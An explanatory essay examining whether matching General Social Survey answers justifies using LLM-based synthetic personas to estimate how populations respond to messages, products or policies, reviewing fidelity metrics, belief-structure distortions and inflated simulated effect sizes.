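# Can agreement with survey data certify synthetic personas for testing interventions on populations?

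## Synthetic personas, the General Social Survey and the claim under test

A synthetic persona is a large language model (a program that generates text by predicting likely continuations) instructed or trained to answer as a person with a given description. Researchers and companies create hundreds or thousands of these personas and treat them as a synthetic population. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) lists their main purposes as pretesting surveys, simulating users and communities, and evaluating AI systems. Developers often support such a population by showing that its answers to an established survey resemble those of real people. In the United States, that survey is frequently the General Social Survey (GSS). Some developers then use the same population to estimate how people would respond to a message, product or policy they have not yet encountered. Researchers dispute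 whether agreement with the survey justifies this further use.

### How a synthetic persona is made

The simplest method is a demographic prompt. The researcher writes a few facts about a person into the text that the model receives, and adds a question. An invented example:

> You are a 58-year-old white woman living in a small town in Ohio. You finished high school, work part-time in a hardware store, lean Republican and go to church most Sundays. Answer the next question as this person would. Should the government spend more, less or about the same on health?

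The researcher records the answer and moves on to the next description. The same model answers for every persona, and only the description changes. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), this kind of prompting is the dominant way to build synthetic users in marketing, consumer research and political surveys.

A persona can consist of a short written backstory instead of a list of facts. The backstory may be fictional or come from a real person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, asked 1,052 US adults to write a brief paragraph about their background and personality, and used each paragraph as a prompt.

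The same study also used a third, much more detailed method, which gives the model a record of what a person has said. An automated interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours, on subjects from childhood to current social issues, and the participants also completed several questionnaires. The interview transcripts averaged 6,491 words. For the most detailed personas, the researchers first removed the questions they intended to score, then put the transcript and questionnaire answers in the prompt together and told the model to imitate that person. A persona modelled this closely on one living person is often called a "digital twin".

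Developers fine-tune a model by training it further on human answers, which shifts its weights towards reproducing them. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, on some participants' interviews and answers, then tested it on other participants. Developers can also use data from experiments. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) cite a Llama model that Binz and colleagues fine-tuned on data from 160 experiments with human subjects.

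The score depends heavily on the method. On GSS questions, Park and colleagues' demographic personas picked the same answer as the real person 60.4% of the time. Combining interviews and questionnaires raised this to 72.8%, and fine-tuning raised it to 75.2%. When the participants answered again two weeks later, they repeated 79.5% of their answers.

### What the General Social Survey is

NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has run the GSS since 1972. The survey's founder, the sociologist James A. Davis, proposed a programme that would monitor social change every year and give the data to all interested researchers without cost or delay. NORC's *About the GSS* lists civil liberties, crime, morality, national spending priorities and psychological well-being among the survey's topics. The National Science Foundation, a US government agency, funds the survey.

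The survey covers adults living in households in the United States. It excludes people in institutions and group quarters, such as prisons and nursing homes. NORC interviewed people only in English until 2004 and has also offered Spanish since 2006. It selects households at random from across the country, so statisticians can generalise from a few thousand respondents to the adult population. The 2024 round aimed for about 3,000 interviews, each lasting around 90 minutes or more, and the combined file for 1972 to 2024 holds 75,699 records. Most interviews have been face to face, but recent rounds also use telephone and web interviews.

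Much of the questionnaire is what NORC calls the replicating core, a set of questions that interviewers repeat from round to round. Some ask about background, such as age and education. Others ask about attitudes, such as views on gun control or confidence in institutions, and a few ask about behaviour, such as attending religious services or voting.

Developers of personas had good reasons to use the GSS as a yardstick. The data are free, the exact wording of every question is on record, and the topics range widely enough that a model cannot do well by knowing one subject. The developers did not design the survey themselves, and social scientists already trust it. NORC's bibliography of work that uses the GSS has more than 25,000 entries, and NORC's *America's Social Mirror* (2025) describes the survey as one of the most cited sources of data in social science.

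However, "agreement with the GSS" can mean either of two comparisons. Some developers compare the spread of their personas' answers with NORC's national results. Park and colleagues instead gave core GSS questions to their own participants, recruited to fill quotas for age, race, party and other characteristics. They then compared each persona's answers with those of the person it was modeled on. The term "survey fidelity" covers both comparisons and means how closely simulated answers match human answers to the same questions, by any metric.

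### Algorithmic fidelity

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known early proposal that a language model could stand in for a sample of people. The paper starts from the common criticism that language models reproduce the prejudices in their training text. Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had many different biases, each shared by some part of the population, and that a suitable description could elicit the bias of a given group. They defined *algorithmic fidelity* as the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social context in a model mirror those in a range of human groups.

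Their test bed was mainly the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters, and not the GSS. For each human respondent they wrote a first-person backstory from that person's answers and let GPT-3 continue it, a procedure they called silicon sampling. The logic is simple to write down. Let $V$ be a vote and $B$ a backstory. Then

$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B).$$

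People who write on the internet are not a representative sample of voters, so a language model's implicit distribution of backstories, $P(B)$, is wrong. Silicon sampling takes $P(B)$ from a representative survey instead and uses the model only to estimate $P(V \mid B)$, the probability that someone with a given backstory votes a certain way. The correction works as long as the model's estimate of that conditional probability is right.

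Argyle and colleagues proposed four criteria for fidelity. Readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones, and they should be able to infer key elements of the backstory from the answers. The answers should follow naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content, and as a whole they should show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data do. The vote results were encouraging on the last two criteria. GPT-3 put Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote in 2016 at 43.2%, against 47.7% among the ANES respondents. In a harder test, the researchers gave the model eleven of a respondent's answers and had it predict the twelfth. The associations between pairs of items were close in strength to those in the human data.

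They set no numerical pass mark for fidelity, but insisted that researchers examine it for both the domain and the demographic groups of interest. They recommended modest uses for silicon samples. Once researchers had established fidelity for a given topic, they could use the samples to try out question wordings, sort through possible measures and find relationships worth studying in people. Others have treated fidelity more directly as grounds for generalizing to people. *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) takes it to be true by definition that high algorithmic fidelity suggests "beliefs elicited from the LLM will generalize to real humans".

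### Personas as stand-ins for a population

Organisations already use personas to try things out before people see them. Echo, a tool from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, helps public officers look for blind spots in a message before publication. GovTech's *Before It Goes Public* illustrates the need with a British poster from January 2021 that urged people to stay at home. The drawings showed women cleaning, teaching and minding children while the only man relaxed on a sofa. The public saw a statement about gender roles, although the government had intended a health message.

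Park and two co-authors of the GSS study founded Simile, a company that sells simulations on a larger scale. Simile reports in *The Simulation Company* that clients use its product to "rehearse earnings calls, model litigation outcomes, and test policy changes". One client, the US pharmacy chain CVS Health, plans to question 100,000 simulated people about store layouts and new product designs, according to Gizmodo. In Britain, Government Transformation's *Permission to go* presents models from another company, Electric Twin, as a way to transform how government develops policy. It cites 96% accuracy in replicating how a population would respond to a question or scenario.

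The polling firm Gallup is also working with Simile, but more cautiously. *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* (Marlar and Ritter) describes agents built from interviews with about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel. Gallup will not use these agents for its published population estimates, but it sees possible value in using them to test how different groups might react to something new before paying for a full study.

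These uses differ in what they require of a simulation. An officer who tests a poster on Echo needs only one persona to raise the awkward reading, and can then judge the objection on its merits. A department that picks the policy with the larger simulated effect is relying on the numbers themselves.

### Intervention tests and treatment effects

An intervention test compares how a population behaves with and without some message, product or policy. Suppose a health service wants to know whether a reminder letter leads more people to book a cancer screening. For each person $i$, let $Y_i(1)$ be the outcome if the letter arrives and $Y_i(0)$ the outcome if it does not, counting a booking as 1 and no booking as 0. These are the person's potential outcomes, and the effect of the letter on that person is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$.

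The average treatment effect is the mean of this difference over the whole population:

$$\tau = E[\,Y(1) - Y(0)\,].$$

A subgroup effect is the same average within one part of the population, for instance people over 65. If $G$ records which group a person belongs to, the effect in group $g$ is

$$\tau_g = E[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid G = g\,].$$

If 40% of people would book without the letter and 44% with it, the average treatment effect is 4 percentage points. With equal numbers of women and men, that average could combine an effect of 7 points among women with 1 point among men.

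A person either receives the letter or doesn't, so nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same person. Experimenters therefore send the letter to randomly chosen people, which makes those who receive it and those who don't alike on average. The difference between the two groups' booking rates then estimates $\tau$.

Personas have no such limit. A researcher can run one persona twice, with the letter in the prompt and without it, and the first run leaves no trace in the second. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), a framework paper from a research programme of decision-context and Artificial Societies, points to this as a route to estimating how effects differ between individual profiles. With $m$ personas and a hat to mark simulated outcomes, the simulated effect is

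$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[\hat{Y}_j(1) - \hat{Y}_j(0)\right].$$

The effect error is the gap between $\hat{\tau}$ and the effect that a human experiment measures. A health service that relies on personas alone does not know how large this gap is, so it needs some other reason to believe that the gap is small. The reason usually given is the survey-fidelity score.

### Validity, and what "certify" and "safe" mean

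Researchers in educational and psychological testing have long asked what a score can be relied on for. In the 1980s, the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity is a judgement about the interpretations and actions that people base on a score. Michael Kane later turned this into a procedure in which test evaluators set out the inferences that lead from the score to its use and check each one. On this view, a test is valid only for particular interpretations and uses. For example, a school may have good evidence that a reading test sorts pupils into suitable classes but no evidence that it predicts who will make a good nurse.

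Some developers of synthetic populations take a similar position. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) ties the evidence a developer must produce to the proposed use. It starts with a synthetic survey that reproduces the share of residents who support a planned data centre expansion. That match would help a council report current opinion, but it would be less obviously relevant to whether an offer of compensation would win over opponents. The benchmark therefore checks whether interventions produce similar changes in synthetic and human responses, and calls for evidence on the subgroups a decision affects.

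Certifying personas for an intervention test means giving sufficient grounds, before anyone has the human result, for believing that the effect error is small enough for the decision. Personas are safe for a decision when that belief is true. Suppose the reminder letter is worth its cost if it raises bookings by at least 2 points, and the service sends it because the personas show a rise of 5. If the true effect is 3, the simulation was wrong by 2 points but the service still made the right choice. If the true effect is 1, the service paid for a letter that was not worth sending. A service that only wanted to choose the better of two letters could tolerate larger errors, provided they inflated both effects equally.

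The marketing of these products also uses "safe" in another sense. In a testimonial published by Simile, a CVS Health executive values the chance to "fail safely in a controlled environment". It is useful that no customer suffers while the simulation runs, but the decision that follows does affect customers, and how much error is tolerable depends on its consequences. Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale's Digital Ethics Lab who studies simulated focus groups in politics, makes a similar point in an interview in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026). He says a party should consider the purpose of the exercise, how risky and reversible the decision is, and how closely the simulated voters resemble real ones. Internal brainstorming easily meets this test, but a decision about whether to enter an alliance does not.

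### The certification argument

Advocates usually make the case for simulated interventions in one sentence. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a policy brief on an earlier version of the study by Park and colleagues, says that highly accurate agents "could enable researchers to test a broad set of interventions and theories", and its examples include public health messages and product launches. The brief adds that current designs still need some improvement before they can be used reliably. The quoted claim combines several inferences, which in their strongest form are as follows.

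1. A high score shows that the personas are accurate on the items tested. In a careful study the researchers keep the target answers out of the model's input, so a match is a prediction and not a copy. Over 150 varied questions and a thousand people, luck cannot account for a large improvement on guesswork.

2. This accuracy extends to other items and to subgroups. Outside fine-tuning, the model has had no practice on the participants' answers to these questions; it works each answer out from the description and its general knowledge. Park and colleagues give the example of a participant who mentions being enrolled in school, from which the model can infer that this person probably has no workplace supervisor. The same ability should serve for a question that nobody has tested. As for subgroups, each one is a set of individuals, and if the individual personas are right then so is any group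 that a researcher forms from them.

3. It extends to changes under an intervention. For a language model, a message is more text in the prompt, just as the description and the question are. Every survey question is already a small stimulus, and the personas have responded to many of them as people do. If $\hat{Y}(0)$ matches $Y(0)$ because the model captures how circumstances, beliefs and wording combine to produce an answer, then adding the message should yield a good estimate of $Y(1)$ by the same process. Perfection is unnecessary. A persona that is too favourable to screening by the same amount with and without the letter still gives the correct difference, since the bias cancels in the subtraction.

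4. Simulated answers then extend to real outcomes. Governments and companies have long made decisions on the strength of what people say in surveys, because stated intentions carry information about behaviour. An accurate simulation of those answers should carry the same information. The GSS core also includes reports of what people do, such as voting and going to church, so a good score on it already reaches beyond opinion. If the personas book more screenings after reading the letter, the health service can expect more bookings when it posts the letter to real people.

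## What a survey-fidelity score measures and what it leaves out

The argument for certification starts from a high survey-fidelity score, but researchers calculate fidelity in several ways, and the same personas can do well on one metric and badly on another. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reviewed 77 papers on language models as stand-ins for human respondents. Of the 52 empirical papers that used simulated answers, 35 checked only whether the average answer to each question matched the human average. Another 11 examined the spread of answers, and six compared the predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions.

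### Matching the average answer

Take an invented survey of five questions, each with answers from 0 to 100.

| Question | Human mean | Simulated mean | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| B | 30 | 42.5 | 12.5 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| D | 70 | 57.5 | 12.5 |
| E | 90 | 65 | 25 |

The correlation between the human and simulated means is 1, the highest possible value. Pearson's correlation, written $r$, measures how closely pairs of numbers follow a straight line. These pairs follow one perfectly because each simulated mean equals $50 + 0.375(h - 50)$, where $h$ is the human mean. Adding a constant to every simulated mean, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves $r$ unchanged. The mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between the two columns, is 15 points.

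If the five questions were about proposals for a town centre, the personas would rank the proposals correctly. But they would put the most popular one at 65 when residents put it at 90, and they would shrink a 20-point difference between proposals next to each other in the ranking to 7.5 points.

Mean absolute error is hard to interpret without a comparison. A model that answered 50 to every question would have an average error of 24 points on this survey, but at most 5 points on a survey where every human mean lay between 45 and 55. An error of 5 points is also larger than the screening letter's 4-point effect. The error cancels out of the estimated effect if it is the same with and without the letter, but that cannot be checked with a survey run without the letter.

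Both metrics use only averages. Ahn and colleagues point out that shuffling the simulated answers to a question, so that each participant gets someone else's prediction, would not change the average.

### Matching the spread of answers

An average can be right when the answers behind it are wrong. Suppose 45% of residents oppose a new road, 10% are neutral and 45% favour it. Among the personas, 10% oppose it, 80% are neutral and 10% favour it. If "oppose" counts as 1 and "favour" as 3, both groups average 2. Total variation distance compares the shares directly:

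$$TV(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|,$$

where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of people and personas who chose option $k$. It runs from 0 to 1. For the road it is 0.70, because 70% of the personas would have to change their answers before the two distributions matched. Earth mover's distance also counts how many steps each answer would have to move along an ordered scale. With this metric, "agree" in place of "strongly agree" is a smaller error than "strongly disagree" in place of "strongly agree".

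Shuffling the answers leaves these distances unchanged too. They are also calculated one question at a time, so they don't show which opinions the same person holds together. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) notes that in many such evaluations the human data are themselves totals, and no individual enters the comparison.

### Matching the person

Individual accuracy requires each persona to represent one real person, and the score is the share of questions on which the two chose the same option. Park and colleagues reported 60.4% for demographic personas, while a rule that gives everyone the sample's most common answer to each question scores 59.3%. The demographic description therefore added about one percentage point over that rule.

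Some GSS questions show the problem clearly. One asks whether a police officer may hit someone who has been verbally abusive, and nearly everybody says no. In the first analysis by Park and colleagues, which used the older model GPT-4o, the personas gave the same answer as 94% of participants, but the correlation between their answers and the participants' was −0.01, so they gave no useful indication of who the exceptions were.

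Cohen's kappa adjusts raw agreement by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The personas that Park and colleagues built from interviews and questionnaires matched 81% of participants' answers about facts and behaviour and 71% of their answers about political attitudes and voting. The corresponding kappas were 0.49 and 0.41, compared with 0.63 and 0.56 between participants' original answers and those they gave two weeks later.

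Individual accuracy also conflicts with a realistic spread of answers whenever a persona's description doesn't determine the answer. Suppose 70% of people who fit a description favour a policy, and the model has no other information about them. Personas that always answer "favour" are right 70% of the time, but they make the group look unanimous. If the personas instead answer "favour" at random 70% of the time, they reproduce the group's split, but their accuracy falls to $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$. A developer who selects personas for individual accuracy will therefore choose the ones that always answer "favour".

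### Accuracy divided by test-retest agreement

People do not always repeat their own answers, and it seems unfair to demand more of a persona than of the person. In the 2024 version of their study, Park and colleagues therefore divided each persona's accuracy by the participant's own test-retest agreement. The interview-based personas matched 68.85% of GSS answers and the participants repeated 81.25% of theirs, which gives the widely quoted figure of 85%. That figure is a ratio, not the percentage of answers the personas got right.

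A persona could get a high ratio without any information about the person it represents. Random guessing would match 27% of answers and score 33%. The current version has a slightly different set of questions, on which participants repeat 79.5% of their answers. Giving the most common answer to each question would match 59.3%, for a score of about 75%.

A more informative scale would put the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer at 0 and the participants' own consistency at 100. On that scale, the current demographic personas score about 5, the interview personas (69.4% accuracy) score 50, and the personas built from interviews and questionnaires (72.8%) score 67. The detailed personas still do well, but the demographic ones, which are much closer to ordinary commercial practice, are barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer.

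Test-retest agreement isn't a strict upper limit on a persona's accuracy either. If someone chooses the same option nine times in ten on a two-option question, two of their answers agree with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$, but a persona that always picks their usual option is right 90% of the time. The GPT-4o personas exceeded test-retest agreement on marital status, with a normalised accuracy of 1.02.

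### The survey as a yardstick

A score also depends on the human answers that serve as its standard. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same political questions up to three times over four years. On some questions, many changed their answers back and forth as if at random. Converse concluded that these people had no real opinion and had answered because somebody asked. He later called such answers "non-attitudes". Others, notably Christopher Achen in 1975, attributed more of the changes to vague questions and found much steadier opinions after allowing for measurement error.

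A later theory, from Zaller and Feldman (1992), explains the instability without assuming that people have no real views. As *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) summarises it, a respondent averages over whatever considerations come to mind at that moment. On another day, a different news story or neighbour comes to mind and the answer shifts. If so, a single survey answer is a noisy measure of a person's view, and a persona that doesn't match it may have missed only the noise.

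Some GSS items are noisier than others. Park and colleagues compared their retest with the work of Michael Hout and Orestes Hastings, who used three interviews with the same GSS respondents, two years apart, to separate measurement error from real change. On their reliability scale, where 1 means no error, the average is 0.97 for demographic facts, 0.64 for views on public spending, 0.61 for confidence in leaders, and 0.57 for attitudes to gender and family. The kinds of opinion a campaign might try to change are therefore among the least reliable items, and an overall GSS score mixes them with easy facts about marriage and work.

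The two-week benchmark appears demanding. Across the 131 items the two studies share, participants' answers two weeks apart correlated at 0.81 on average, above the average reliability of 0.73. Some participants may have remembered their first answers.

Survey answers also depend on wording. NORC asks some GSS respondents about spending on "welfare" and others about "assistance to the poor", and support is much higher for the second phrase. A developer whose personas match the result for one phrase has not established what the public thinks about helping poor people in general, let alone how it would react to a new slogan.

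Answers can also change with the survey mode (speaking to an interviewer or filling in a form). Some GSS questions have a "depends" option that interviewers accept only if the respondent volunteers it, while some web respondents saw it on the screen. Park and colleagues checked how far such differences could account for their results. The public 2022 GSS differed from their own participants' answers by an average total variation distance of 0.071. Restricting the GSS to web respondents lowered this only to 0.067, and weighting it to resemble their sample did not help. The distance was 0.020 for the participants' own answers two weeks later, 0.106 for personas built from interviews and questionnaires, and 0.244 for demographic personas.

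An ordinary published survey, the GSS, therefore described the sample better than any of the simulations. It predicted individuals poorly, since the most common GSS answer matched only 56.3% of participants' answers to those questions. But a department that only wants the national split on a question already in the GSS has little reason to run a simulation.

### Published answers in the training data

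Anyone can download the General Social Survey (GSS), so its results may be in a model's training data, and the model could then reproduce the totals from memory. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) compares a panel of personas with asking language models directly for the population's answers, without simulating respondents. The direct query could match published survey totals better than the panel did. On targets with no published table, neither method beat repeating the national figures.

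This shows that a good match with published totals is weak evidence that the models simulated anyone, though it doesn't prove that they had memorised the surveys. In the same work, the answer format had a large influence on the results. When personas had to tick every option that applied, 66 of 128 option slots across models and questionnaires received no ticks. No slots were empty when the models instead gave a probability for each option.

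Memorised totals are a smaller worry for the individual scores of Park and colleagues, because no public table contains a particular participant's answers. Knowledge of past surveys could still help a model infer, for example, that a religious conservative probably opposes abortion. That is a legitimate way to predict answers to an old question, but there are no past results to draw on for a message written last week.

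### How much of a persona's answer is about the person

Ahn and colleagues designed their study to separate knowledge of the question from knowledge of the person. They split each human answer into the average for that question (the item mean) and the person's deviation from it. If the average rating of a policy is 60 and one participant gives it 75, the deviation is +15.

Their main test used 18 studies with digital twins built from participants' extensive earlier survey records. Across 133 items from these studies, none of them from the GSS, GPT-4.1's average answers correlated with the human averages at $r = .774$. After the researchers subtracted the human item means from both sets of answers, the squared correlation was only 4.44%. GPT-4.1 therefore predicted fairly well which questions would receive high ratings, but very poorly which people would give them.

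They also predicted each participant's answer from the average of the other participants' answers. This baseline beat the language model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point accuracy scale. On one of them, Twin-2K-500, it reached 92.6% of test-retest accuracy, while the personas reached 89.0%. The comparison slightly favors the baseline, because it uses human answers to the question being predicted, which a company with a new question doesn't have. Even so, personas could score 89% without adding any information about individuals.

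Noise cannot explain most of the failure. Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61.2% of the variance in their deviations persisted. Of this, 6.4 percentage points came from a general tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people. The other 54.8 points came from deviations specific to a question, such as one person's unusual liking for a particular policy. The personas recovered about a tenth of that question-specific part, while the participants' own earlier answers recovered 58%.

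The model explained 0.10% of the variance in deviations with an empty description, 2.19% with demographics, and 4.44% with the full survey record. A conventional regression that learned from other participants' answers explained 9.00% using the same records, so the records contained usable information that the personas did not reflect.

Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers improved the spread of its answers, from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but worsened other measures. The correlation with human item means fell from .77 to .59, the average error in those means grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points, and the model recovered less of the question-specific signal.

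### What richer personas add

Park and colleagues obtained much better individual results. Their personas, built from interviews and questionnaires, beat guessing the most common answer by 13.5 percentage points. Without training on other participants' answers, the personas also matched a conventional machine-learning model that had trained on about 840 of those answers for each question (72.8% against 72.6%). This is a substantial achievement, especially for questions on which no human data exist.

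The richer personas also answered more like their own participants than like a generic respondent. To simulate a generic respondent, Park and colleagues ran the model with no information about the person. Personas built from demographics agreed with this blank persona on 75% of questions and with the real person on 61%. Personas built from interviews and questionnaires agreed with the blank persona on 64% and with the real person on 73%. Removing 80% of the interview transcript lowered the interview personas' accuracy only slightly, from 69.4% to 67.1%.

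Part of the gap between the two studies may come from how closely the record relates to the question. The interviews stated the answer to about one in ten scored GSS items and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. The questionnaire personas also had the answers to neighbouring GSS questions, which often concern the same subject. In their 2024 version, Park and colleagues ran a stricter test on 100 participants, building personas from survey and game responses but removing everything in the same category as the question. These personas had a normalised accuracy of 76%, about the same as choosing the most common answer to each question. The model has changed since, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that much of the questionnaire personas' accuracy comes from neighbouring answers.

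Ahn and colleagues found a similar pattern. On ten questions about support for policies, the personas recovered question-specific signal equal to 13.4 percentage points of the variance in deviations. On 29 other questions they recovered only 0.4 points, although people's answers to these were nearly as stable. Accuracy on tested items therefore extends to new items only if the persona's record is relevant to them. A developer who plans to test a message about vaccines should give more weight to the personas' performance on untouched health questions than to an average over the GSS.

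In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared more and less detailed descriptions of people in a Dutch panel. They built personas for 500 people per task from answers given before 2023 and tested them on later answers. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of the answers to the panel's core questions without any personal information, and 53.1% with background details, a summary of past answers and the most relevant of those answers. The overall distributions improved more, with their distance from the human answers falling from 0.530 to 0.306 on a measure where 0 is a perfect match.

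They also sorted the humans and the personas into clusters of similar respondents. A score of 0 means that the two sets of clusters agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means that they are identical. GPT-5.4 scored 0.000 even with the richest description, and the highest score of any model was 0.133. A marketer who used the personas to divide customers into types would have found types that did not match the real ones, despite the better totals.

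### Opinions that fit together too neatly

Political scientists use "constraint" to mean how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. Constraint is high in a population where everyone who favours gun control also favours higher taxes and legal abortion, and low where people combine these views freely. Converse found much less constraint in the general public than among political elites.

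Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 language models with the 2024 GSS on 52 attitude questions. They gave the models demographic descriptions and estimated how strongly each pair of attitudes correlated. One of their measures was the share of variance on the first principal component. If each respondent is a point in a space with one axis per question, this component is the direction in which the points are most spread out. In opinion data, it often resembles a left–right scale. Its share of the variance would be about 2% if the 52 opinions were all unrelated and 100% if one ideology determined them all.

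Across the models, constraint was substantially higher among the personas than among people. When Barrie and Cerina accounted for demographic traits, it fell much more for the personas than for people, which suggests that the models rely too heavily on associations with age, race or party. The personas' answers were too concentrated on the leading dimension and lacked the secondary patterns found in the GSS.

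Park and colleagues measured the same problem as one of eight distortions. The table compares demographic personas with those built from interviews and questionnaires. The reference for the last measure is the participants' own change over two weeks.

| Distortion | Demographic | Interview and questionnaire | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in item means, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
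| Spread of answers, relative to participants | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Earth mover's distance, in answer steps | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Average strength of correlation between two items | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Variance on the first principal component | 43% | 24% | 14% |
| Average strength of correlation with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Simulated effect size divided by human effect size (median) | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
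| Excess of earnings-maximising choices in games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

The richer descriptions closed between 46% and 64% of the gap on seven of the eight measures and none of it on the eighth. Fine-tuning on the interviews and questionnaires closed a median of 69% of the gap, compared with 53.5% for prompting.

Any method that gives its best guess for each person compresses the spread of answers somewhat. Predictions from the machine-learning model that Park and colleagues trained had 0.85 times the human spread, and their correlations between items were 1.45 times as strong as the participants'. The correlations were 1.74 times as strong for the richer personas and 2.83 times as strong for the demographic personas, so the language model was responsible for only part of the excess.

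Noise in human answers accounts for another part, because random error weakens the correlations observed in a survey. If two attitudes truly correlate at 0.5 and each is measured with a reliability of 0.61, the correlation in the survey will be about 0.3. Personas have much less of this noise. The richer personas gave the same GSS answer 95% of the time when Park and colleagues ran them twice, compared with 80% for the human participants. Correlations between items were about twice as strong in personas built from interviews alone as in humans, and 1.43 times as strong after correcting both for noise.

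Suchecki and Florès offer an explanation for what remains. They built 14,000 personas from respondents to the European Social Survey, then compared the personas' answers to 15 attitude questions with the respondents' own. The attributes in the persona descriptions accounted for 19% of the variance in the human answers. In the personas' answers, the same attributes produced variation equal to 62% of the total human variance with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% with GPT-5-mini. The personas' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average answer for people with the same profile, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the answers of the individual respondents they were based on. On this account, the model behaves more like someone estimating a group's typical view from a few clues than like one member of the group.

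Adding randomness does little to solve the problem. When Suchecki and Florès ran the same personas repeatedly, the variation between runs equaled only 12% of the human variation that the persona descriptions left unexplained. Noise can also make personas look better than they are. The personas that Park and colleagues built from short self-written paragraphs had weaker correlations between items than the richer personas, so they looked more human on that measure, but they were the least accurate about individuals. Fine-tuning doesn't always work either. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites work by Williams and colleagues in which neither persona prompting nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes.

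A useful check is to compare the personas with a statistical model that involves no language model. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) uses a Gaussian copula, which estimates the distribution of answers to each question and the correlations between answers from human data, then generates artificial respondents with the same properties. If personas reproduce these properties less well than the copula does, the language model has added nothing by that measure. The copula can't predict answers to a question that people have not yet answered, which is the task developers want personas for.

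Excess constraint, meaning opinions that are more strongly correlated in the personas than in the population, can distort an intervention test even when the personas match the survey totals on every question. Suppose half of the population supports wind farms and half supports lower taxes, and the two opinions are unrelated. A quarter of people then support wind farms but oppose lower taxes. If the personas have the same totals but a correlation of 0.6 between the opinions, that group shrinks to 10%. A message that persuades 20% of this group and nobody else would then persuade 5% of the real population but 2% of the simulated one. Comparing the original totals would not reveal this error, because they are the same in both populations.

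### Beyond the questionnaire: games and experiments

Park and colleagues also tested their personas on five economic games. Participants played these for real money, deciding, for instance, how much to give to a stranger or contribute to a common fund. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the sample average for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The five types of persona had errors between 0.27 and 0.29, and the participants' own error on retest was 0.21. The detailed descriptions that had worked so well on the GSS did not reduce the error in the games.

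When Park and colleagues correlated each participant's five choices with the persona's, the average correlation was 0.45 for the richest personas and 0.56 for the demographic ones. Much of that correlation arose because some games attract larger amounts than others and the personas reproduced this pattern, which hid how weakly they predicted differences between people. Within a single game, the correlation across people averaged only 0.11 for the richest personas and 0.04 for the demographic ones, compared with 0.44 between participants' original and retest choices.

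The personas often stayed near the model's default. With no information about the person, the model sent half its money in a trust game and contributed half to the common fund. Participants sent 68% and contributed 74%, while the most detailed personas sent 52% and contributed 56%. Interviews may reveal what people value, as Park and colleagues suggest, without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

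The experiments come closest to an intervention test. Park and colleagues randomly assigned participants to conditions in five published social-science experiments and ran the personas through the same materials. They measured each effect with Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average answers in two conditions divided by the spread of answers within them.

| Subject of the experiment | Participants | Interview and questionnaire personas | Demographic personas |
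|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived intent and judgements of harm | 0.41 | 0.81 | 2.52 |
| Fairness and emotional reactions | 0.37 | 2.71 | 5.61 |
| Benefits of intervening in a conflict | 0.90 | 5.18 | 7.38 |
| Willingness to harm dehumanised people | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0.23 |
| Power and trust | 0.33 | 1.62 | 32.37 |

The median simulated effect was 4.9 times the human effect with the richer personas and 8.2 times with the demographic ones. Because $d$ divides the difference between conditions by the spread of answers, personas that answer too uniformly produce larger values even when the difference is right. This lack of spread accounted for 37% of the inflation with the richer personas, measured on a logarithmic scale over the four experiments with a clear human effect. The rest came from differences between conditions that were too large.

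A researcher who used these figures to plan a study would recruit far too few people. In the experiment on power and trust, detecting the human effect requires 145 participants in each condition, but a calculation based on the effect among the richer personas gives only 8.

Fine-tuning lowered the median ratio to 1.0, but the model had trained on other participants' answers to the same five experiments, so this did not test it on a new intervention. It also predicted no effect in the fairness experiment, where people showed a clear one.

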